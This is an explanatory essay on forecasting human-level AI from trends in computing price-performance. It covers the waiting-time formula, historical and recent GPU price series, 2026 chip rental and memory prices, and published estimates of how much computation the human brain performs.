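# Forecasting AI from computing prices, and how AI-driven research would change the forecast

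## The argument from cheaper computing to human-level AI

Forecasters can use computing prices to estimate when human-level AI, meaning machines that can do the mental work people do, will arrive. They estimate how fast a computer must run to match a human brain, check how fast a computer a given sum buys today, and calculate how many years prices must fall before that sum buys one fast enough. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made similar arguments.

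The method appeals to forecasters because computing prices have a long numerical record, while nobody has a comparable record of how fast researchers come up with good ideas about intelligence.

### Computation as a quantity

People now usually measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers held in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) lists a V100, a graphics chip costing about $10,000, at up to roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, costing about $1 billion, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷.

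Moravec uses an older unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any basic step of a program, so one MIPS is not quite the same as a million FLOP/s, and the MIPS figure varies with the test program and the chip design. Anders Sandberg complained about this in a published comment on the paper. Moravec replied that the standard test suites usually agree to within a factor of two. That is tolerable for this sort of forecast, since it amounts to one doubling.

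Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it as FLOP/s per dollar for graphics chips (GPUs), which do much of the computing in AI. It can rise because chips get faster or because they get cheaper. Between 2004 and 2013, the prices of Intel's consumer processors fell 42% a year while their performance rose 29% a year, according to figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The measure is a bit crude because Our World in Data uses theoretical peak speed and the purchase price, and leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling.

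Moore's law, which people often cite in this argument, was Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's description of how densely manufacturers could pack circuits onto a chip. Bostrom suggested restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since engineers might find ways to increase that power without shrinking transistors.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, a period called its doubling time.

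All of this concerns the speed a computer needs to run a finished AI system. Developers must first train the system by running it a great many times and adjusting it as they go. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 5 million games, as Carlsmith notes. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, rather than a rate per second. The European Union's AI Act, in the text given in *AI Act Documents*, sets a threshold for training compute at 10²⁵ operations. A single V100 at peak speed would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and Fugaku about 290 days. So a computer can be fast enough to run a system but far too slow to train it. Moravec recognized this in 1998 and imagined that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot sold.

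Algorithmic progress also lowers the cost of reaching a given result, because better methods need less computation. Halving the operations a task requires saves the buyer as much as halving the price of computing. Price-performance figures do not include these savings.

### The premises

Written out as premises, the argument is short.

1. Price-performance grows at a known rate.
2. Researchers can estimate the computing capacity of the human brain.
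3. Machines of comparable ability follow soon after comparable hardware becomes affordable.

Therefore a forecaster can calculate roughly when human-level AI will arrive.

The argument depends mostly on the step from hardware to ability, which forecasters have often skipped. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of AI and identified a type they called "Moore's law hence AI". They classed it as a bet on "grind", meaning that a large but predictable amount of work will be enough. Project managers can forecast such work fairly well, but new insights are hard for anyone to predict. A date derived from chip prices is therefore only as reliable as the forecaster's case that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this case was often missing. Carlsmith points out, however, that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised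 the problem and offered further arguments to address it.

The argument also has a fourth premise, usually unstated, that the people and methods producing the trend will stay much the same until the target date. Making chips cheaper takes many people and a lot of money. Bostrom wrote in the late 1990s that a new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. All of these figures had been growing, and he warned that progress could slow once the funding levelled off. The premise would also fail if AI systems took over part of the research and sped it up.

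Bostrom and Kurzweil both considered this kind of feedback. Bostrom expected AIs to help build better AIs only after they reached human level, so the feedback doesn't change the date he calculated for reaching it. Kurzweil included feedback in his equations, with better computers helping engineers design the next ones, but he fitted the curve to twentieth-century machines, which were designed by people.

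### The waiting-time formula

If price-performance doubles at a steady pace, then after *n* doublings a fixed budget buys 2ⁿ times the speed it buys now. The forecaster wants the *n* at which that speed reaches the target. This is the base-2 logarithm (log₂) of the gap, the number of times one must double 1 to get there. Hence:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required speed / speed affordable now)

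Closing a millionfold gap in price-performance takes almost exactly 20 doublings, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. That would take 20 years if it doubles every year, 30 years if every 18 months, and 40 years if every two years.

Moravec faced a gap of roughly a millionfold. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec supposed that a researcher's workstation ran at 100 MIPS, that full human performance needed 100 million MIPS (Moravec's estimate for the brain), and that the cost of computing halved each year. On those assumptions, AI arrives in "year 20". The data table in the same paper gives nearly the same gap. Its last entry, a 1997 Gateway personal computer, delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000, 19.7 doublings short of the target. Counting from 1997, computers would reach the target in about 2017 with yearly doubling, 2026 or 2027 with 18-month doubling, and 2036 with two-year doubling. Moravec's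 published answer, the 2020s, fits the 18-month pace better than the 12-month pace that the paper reports for the late 1990s.

Moravec also used the model to estimate how much sooner the hardware would suffice if fewer researchers each had more computing. If seven-eighths of the researchers were dismissed and the rest each got eight times the computing, the date would move up to year 17, because eight is three doublings. With only ten researchers, each using a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware would suffice in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. Hanson answered that the model left out trial and error, since it did not specify how many attempts AI would take or how the rate of attempts depended on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Hanson added that if extra workers never got in each other's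 way, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware got cheap.

The formula also needs a budget, and choosing one requires a judgement about economics. Moravec set it at about $1,000 per artificial brain, reasoning that such machines make economic sense only when they cost less than people. That limit looks very strict. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* estimates that a $1,000 brain used 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, and could earn at least several hundred times that. Raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 million shortens the wait by ten doublings in speed per dollar, if a dollar buys the same speed at both scales.

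### What an error costs

The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, so even a large mistake about the brain moves the date only modestly. A tenfold error in the target changes the wait by log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings. The wait is also proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same percentage.

| Doubling time | Wait for a millionfold gap | Added if the target is ten times higher |
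|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 30 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.7 years | 34 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 years | 40 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.46 years | 49 years | 8.2 years |

The 1.7-year row uses the recent figure for AI chips. The last row uses the doubling time for GPUs in general from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*.

The early forecasters knew that even a large change in the estimate of the computing required would move the predicted date by only a few years, and they relied on this. Bostrom wrote that raising the highest estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold would add three to five years. Kurzweil wrote that a factor of 100 amounted to about six years, and concluded that errors of several powers of ten hardly mattered.

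They had less to say about the growth rate. The millionfold case requires about 20 doublings, so changing the doubling time from one year to two adds 20 years. If the one-year rate were right, a forecaster would have to misjudge the brain by another factor of a million to make an equally large error. Careful measurement of recent prices does not remove this uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, so 20 doublings could take anywhere from 28 to 46 years.

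Published dates show the same pattern. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing to simulate a brain at various levels of detail, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the results. For a simulation needing 10²² FLOP/s, they estimated 2068 if prices followed the trend for commodity computers and 2033 if they followed the trend for supercomputers. For a far more detailed simulation, needing 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the dates were 2087 and 2044. The thousandfold increase in required computing moved the date by 19 years on the first trend and 11 on the second, while the choice of trend moved it by at least 35 years.

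A tenfold error in a brain estimate shifts the forecast by only the time that 3.3 doublings take, but this assumes that the doublings continue. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, or past 2012. He forecast that computers would reach his lower target, 10¹⁴ operations per second, between 2004 and 2008, and his higher one, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold disagreement about the brain therefore added ten or fifteen years to the forecast and carried it into a period for which he no longer trusted the trend. An error of a given size also matters more, relative to the remaining wait, as computers approach the target. When they are a factor of ten short, a tenfold error in the target either doubles the wait or means that it is already over.

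### Hardware, feasibility and construction

The formula gives a hardware forecast, which is the year in which a chosen sum of money will buy brain-equivalent computing. Brain-equivalent here means fast enough to perform the tasks a brain performs. Writers often confuse this forecast with forecasts of when AI will become possible and of when somebody will build it.

Human-level AI becomes feasible when someone could produce it, which requires software, training compute and data as well as a fast enough machine. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", but "necessary" is too strong if it means matching the estimated speed of the brain. Carlsmith says that evidence from the brain points to a speed that would be enough, and that the minimum could be lower. Human-level AI could therefore become feasible after the hardware date if the software is hard to develop, or before it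 if good algorithms need less speed than the brain estimate or if someone uses a machine far more expensive than $1,000.

A feasible system will be built only if someone is willing to pay for it, and trends in computing prices don't measure that willingness. Moravec judged in 1998 that the largest supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He still did not expect AI from them, because their owners had more valuable work for them than imitating one person. When a reader, David Villa, asked why nobody should spend the money anyway, Moravec answered that a serious attempt would cost at least hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay off.

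Bostrom separated these questions better than most. He first estimated when powerful enough hardware would exist, then allowed up to a decade more for AI researchers to get access to it. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would need fifteen years to learn enough about how the brain works to guide the software, and he treated demand separately. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) by 2033 at under 50%.

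Katja Grace (2015) ran the same check on cheap hardware. If Moravec's brain estimate, the price data and the unit conversions were all right, and hardware mattered much more than software, then "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no such revolution in 2015, so at least one of those conditions was false.

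## How steadily computing has become cheaper

The accuracy of the price data is the easiest condition of Grace's argument to check, because several researchers have compiled long price series. All of them show that computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1940s. They also show that the pace has changed several times, so different periods give very different doubling times.

### The record up to the late 1990s

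Moravec plotted the MIPS that $1,000 bought for about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, or one doubling every four years. Electronic machines then brought a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, or one doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The points curved upward on a logarithmic chart, where steady growth would make a straight line, and Moravec thought the doubling time might shrink further. Growth had sped up partly because competition had increased and engineers were using computers to automate the design of new ones. The time needed to bring out a new generation had fallen from two years in the early 1980s to under nine months.

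Kurzweil drew a stronger conclusion from 49 machines. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil read this as growth whose rate itself grows exponentially. On this view each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a new one takes over. Moore's law describes only the fifth in the sequence, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil fitted the twentieth-century data with a formula:

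calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The year appears in an exponent inside another exponent, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about 11 months in 2025.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated what it cost to perform standard tasks on 235 devices, counting running costs as well as the purchase price. His estimates roughly agree with Moravec's for the electronic era, but they are not a fully independent check because one of the performance measures is a formula of Moravec's. Nordhaus's rates imply that the cost of a computation halved every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and every 1.1 years after that.

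Nordhaus disagrees with Moravec and Kurzweil about the period before the mid-1940s. They saw a gradual speed-up, but his data, though poor for those years, show a sharp break around 1944. He found that the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person calculating by hand, and that costs fell by less than 1% a year until 1945. Progress after the break was uneven. The time it took for costs to halve rose from 1.5 years in the decade after 1945 to 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, a slowdown Nordhaus could not explain, then dropped to 0.9 years in the following decade.

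If the chart ends in 2000, a curve that bends steadily upward looks much like a line with kinks at 1945 and 1985. The difference matters for the forecast because only the curve implies that growth will keep speeding up.

### The speed-up after 1998

The acceleration did not last. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years between 2000 and 2005, every 3.4 years between 2005 and 2015, and only about every 21 years between 2015 and 2022. The paper's published rates use base-10 logarithms, so a price decline of "19.5%" a year in its table means that a dollar bought 57% more computing each year.

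The 21-year figure probably exaggerates the stall. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them computing became more expensive after 2015. Two of the others, which measure how much work a chip completes when it handles many tasks at once, give doubling times of about six and seven years. Those are still much longer than the one-year doubling time of the late 1990s. Chip shortages during the pandemic may also have slowed the decline in prices, although the slowdown had begun earlier.

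Heat was a major reason that clock speeds stalled after about 2004. Until then, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, a regularity called Dennard scaling, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip of the same size without making it hotter. When Dennard scaling ended, manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead of raising clock speeds. Extra cores help only with work that programmers can divide into parts. AI calculations divide very well because they mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, and GPUs are built to do this kind of work in parallel.

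GPUs improved faster than CPUs, but not at the pace of the 1990s. Epoch AI examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval: 2.24 to 2.72). That is a gain of about 70-fold over 15 years, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives more than 25,000-fold for the same period.

For the 26 models in the sample that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The interval was 1.5 to 3.1 years, so the difference from other GPUs could be chance. Epoch AI also suspected that laboratories had simply started to buy better chips, and regarded 2.5 years as the more reliable figure. When Coyle and Hampton split Epoch AI's data at 2015, they found a slowdown, with a doubling time of 2.1 years before that date and 3.7 years after it.

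Performance per dollar has recently grown faster. Epoch AI estimated that it rose by an average of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, based on sales of 24 kinds of AI chip, weighted by spending. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on NVIDIA's H100 and its close relatives. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. Because these rates differ so much, a forecast that extended either period alone would be badly wrong.

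A comparison over a longer period supports the average. NVIDIA's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, so cost-effectiveness doubled 5.2 times in about nine years, or once every 1.7 years.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that NVIDIA designed for data centres between 2007 and 2025. Speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. These figures use launch prices that are not adjusted for inflation, which makes them slightly low compared with Epoch AI's.

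| Series | Hardware | Period | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Calculators | 1900–1940 | 4 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Epoch AI | GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
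| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The evidence therefore supports the premise that computing keeps getting cheaper, but gives weaker support to the premise that it does so at a known rate. AI chips now improve a little more slowly than the doubling every 18 months that Moravec gave for the 1980s, and this followed a long period of slower improvement that neither Moravec nor Kurzweil expected.

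### Why the figures differ

Analysts disagree partly because they count different things as an operation. A computer can store a number in 32 bits (binary digits), or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Switching to fewer bits can therefore look like a faster trend.

Suppose a $10,000 chip performs 10 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and six years later a chip at the same price after inflation performs 40 trillion. Speed per dollar has grown fourfold, so it has doubled every three years. But the newer chip can also do 8-bit arithmetic. Its speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits is halved, so it performs about 160 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Comparing this with the old chip's 32-bit speed gives a sixteenfold gain and a doubling time of 18 months.

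The two extra doublings are a real saving if the buyer's software works as well with 8-bit numbers, but they happen only once. If the next chip also uses 8 bits, the doubling time goes back to three years. A forecaster who thinks 20 more doublings are needed would predict a wait of 30 years from the apparent trend and 60 from the underlying one.

Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. In the example, the old chip scores 10 × 32 = 320 and the new one 160 × 8 = 1,280, which restores the fourfold gain. The correction is imperfect when a chip is disproportionately fast in one format. NVIDIA's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its 4-bit score is still about 55% higher than its 8-bit score.

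"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes a 25-fold improvement in GPU speed every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4 and gives nearly double their own estimate of progress. Their 16-bit series contains a smaller jump of the same kind, because it uses 32-bit speeds for NVIDIA's chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits.

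Most of the GPU figures are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough from memory. In the same NVIDIA data, memory bandwidth per dollar (the rate at which data move between memory and processor, divided by price) grew by only 7.8% a year. At these rates, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar would grow about 31-fold in ten years, while memory bandwidth per dollar would about double. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data therefore gains much less than the trend in peak speed per dollar suggests.

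Moravec relied on the observation that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and he estimated that the brain had the same ratio. This pattern no longer holds for NVIDIA's data-centre chips, whose memory has grown by 23% a year since 2007 while their 16-bit speed has grown by 62%. A forecast based only on arithmetic speed may therefore give too early a date for a machine that also needs memory on the scale of the brain.

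Measuring performance with real programs avoids relying on peak speeds, but the result then depends on which programs are chosen. Nordhaus compared two test suites on the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 27% a year on one suite and by 46% on the other.

Prices are also hard to measure, because most AI chips have no list price. Epoch AI uses reported deals and executives' statements to estimate what large buyers paid. For NVIDIA's chips, that price includes a large profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, and Epoch AI counts only what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. An outside customer would see a smaller advantage, because Google adds its own margin when it rents the chips out.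 If competition forced NVIDIA's margins down, price-performance would jump without any advance in engineering.

### Chip rents and memory prices in 2026

Many users rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. A chip does the same amount of work per hour from one month to the next, so a 20% rise in its rent raises the price of computing on it by 20%.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that from late 2025, demand for NVIDIA's H100, a chip launched in 2022, held firm and in many cases strengthened. The industry had expected H100 rents to fall considerably once the more economical Blackwell chips arrived. The journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an hour on an H100 cost $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn on 7 September 2026, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that could not get enough of the newest chips were turning back to the old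 ones.

The cloud company Nebius then raised its GPU rental prices, effective 1 October. The H100 rose 17% to $4.50 an hour and the newer B300 rose 21% to $9.50, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

It is harder to tell how high rents are than whether they are rising or falling. In mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 for the B200 on 28 November, which is 41% above Ornn's September price for that chip. Some of that gap may come from different methods.

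Memory prices rose much more. Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI chips, rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and were expected to rise another 20% in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together these rises would triple the price in nine months. The research firm TrendForce forecast a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10–15% for conventional DRAM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). That would still leave prices at about 2.8 times their first-quarter level.

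TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will rise by 50% in 2027. These estimates imply that their capital spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027.

DRAM prices do not look likely to fall soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. By contrast, TrendForce found in December that manufacturers were still expanding capacity and shipping more memory, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Even so, TrendForce forecasts that price rises will only slow in 2027, to between zero and 5% a quarter, according to EconoTimes'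 *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Computation became more expensive in 2026 for people who kept renting the same chips and for anyone who had to buy memory. It is less clear whether it did for buyers who moved to newer chips, since a better chip can make up for a higher price. Epoch AI's purchase series ends in 2025 and covers only the AI chip, not the rest of the server.

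The price rise so far has little effect on a long-range forecast. A 22% rise cancels 0.29 of a doubling in computing per dollar, or about six months of progress at the 2023–2025 rate. Even a lasting doubling of prices would delay the forecast date by only 1.7 years. A shortage would cause a longer delay if it kept prices rising as fast as chips improved for years.

### Limits over the next decade

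Predictions that chip progress is about to end have a poor record. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, engineers gave detailed reasons why progress would soon end. Progress then sped up, partly because laboratories already had solutions that manufacturers had not yet needed. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, with details near 0.1 micrometres, Moravec expected the same outcome.

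The second set of warnings was more accurate than Moravec allowed. The articles suggested that progress might end in about a decade, partly because of heat. Progress continued, but heat stopped the rise in clock speeds within that decade, and the gains in CPU price-performance shrank soon afterwards. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over.

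AI chips have kept improving since then, but several of their recent gains came from sources that will run out or cost more:

- **Number formats.** The newest chips already work with 4-bit numbers. Only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit.
- **Specialised circuits.** In 2017 NVIDIA added units that do nothing but multiply and add tables of numbers. They raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten, together with the introduction of 16-bit circuits the year before. Designers can refine such units, but they cannot introduce them a second time.
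- **Chip size.** The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, and NVIDIA's chips had nearly filled it. NVIDIA's plan for Blackwell and later generations is to join several pieces of silicon into one processor. This makes the product faster, but the buyer also pays for more silicon.
- **Power.** NVIDIA's top data-centre chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, so electricity adds more to the cost of running it.

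Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore describe specialisation as a way to keep performance rising "at least temporarily". These limits make it risky to assume that the fastest recent rate will continue. However, none of them sets a date when progress must stop, and engineers may find new sources of improvement, as they did in the 1970s.

The range of plausible outcomes is wide. If AI chips improve at the rate Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015, a dollar will buy about 6.5 times as much computing in ten years. It will buy 17 times as much at Epoch AI's long-run GPU rate, and 54 times as much at the 2023–2025 rate. If computing per dollar doubled every year, as it did in the late 1990s, it would grow about 1,000-fold. In the recent data, only the changeover to Blackwell has come near that pace.

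## How much computation the human brain performs

Researchers can only estimate how much computation the brain performs. Some take a part of the brain whose job they understand, work out how much computation a computer needs to do the same job, and scale that up to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between brain cells and assign a number of operations to each. The best-known estimates lie between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a few are far higher.

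### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and programmers had already written robot-vision software that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries information about one small patch of the image, such as whether the light varies across the patch or changes over time. Moravec treated this as one detection of an edge or a movement. Robot-vision programs took about 100 instructions per detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second. So:

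1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, a computer needs 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, to match the whole brain.

Moravec's earlier estimate, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, was lower, at 10¹³. He started from the same 10⁹ for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons (nerve cells) instead of by volume. He later switched to volume because, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by the neuron counts in the 1998 paper would give an even lower figure, 10¹², since that paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio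 of only 1,000.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg argued that the retina and the brain should be compared by neuron count because their structures differ too much to compare by volume. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But he estimated that the brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina by neuron count, which would lower the estimate to between 10¹² and 10¹³.

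Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons or one twice as large with the same materials and energy, so it should favour whatever computes most per unit of volume. This is a reasonable argument for using volume, but it doesn't show that the retina is typical, and Moravec accepted that it might not be. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into the average part of the brain. On the other hand, the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there.

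The volume ratio is uncertain too. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites measurements from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that put the retina at 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain would then be about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method would give 4 × 10¹². Scaling by the number of synapses, the junctions that pass signals between neurons, instead of by volume gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

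Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that processed moves about as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, or about 1/30 of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to a task as strange as chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, a machine with 1/30 of the brain's power should play about as well as Kasparov, as Deep Blue did.

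The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about 1/3,000, which isn't obviously wrong. In the same paper, Moravec put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which implies an efficiency of less than one part in a hundred trillion. If efficiency can vary so much between tasks, almost any estimate of the brain's computation can be made to fit the chess result by assuming a suitable efficiency.

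### What else the retina does

An advantage of starting from a function is that the researcher need not know which parts of a cell do the computing. Paul Hughes, another commenter, objected that Moravec had ignored microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, and that including them would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared the output of the whole retina with the output of a program, so his figure already included anything that microtubules contributed, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

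Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, adapt to an enormous range of brightness, and suppress vision while the eye darts from one point to another. Carlsmith lists these as gaps in Moravec's estimate, though he wasn't sure how many of them scientists knew about in the 1990s.

More recent models of the retina use far more computation than Moravec estimated. His figures work out at 1,000 instructions a second for each nerve fibre. Carlsmith estimated that a neural network trained to predict the signals of salamander retinal cells uses about 10⁷ FLOP/s per fibre, and that a similar network for primate cells uses about 10⁸. Scaling these models up to the whole brain in various ways gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

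Carlsmith treats the higher numbers as weak evidence, with good reason. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells responding to an image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, an object-recognition program, can sort ten much larger colour images a second into 1,000 categories with half as much computation, and it must do some of the retina's work along the way, such as finding edges. The retina models therefore probably use more computation than the retina's task requires. Their designers wanted to reproduce the exact pattern of signals and had not tried to find the smallest network that could do the job.

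### Counting signals

Sandberg also offered an alternative estimate based on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He assumed that its 30 billion cells form columns of about 100, each acting as a single unit, and rounded the number of columns to 10⁸. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal counts as one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

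The rounding affects the result more than it might seem, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Thirty billion cells divided by 100 is 3 × 10⁸ columns, so without the rounding, Sandberg's method gives 9 × 10¹⁶.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation from the connections between individual neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His 2005 book gives a similar estimate. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records his figure for all living human brains as 10²⁶ calculations a second, which is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for each of the roughly 6.5 billion people alive at the time.

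Carlsmith collected many estimates of this kind. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated about 10¹² operations a second in 1996, assuming fewer neurons, ten signals a second, and one operation for every 64 signals. Bostrom assumed 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second, and five bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷.

| Estimate | Connections | Signals a second on each | Operations per signal | Operations a second |
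|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Sandberg | 10¹⁴, between columns | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

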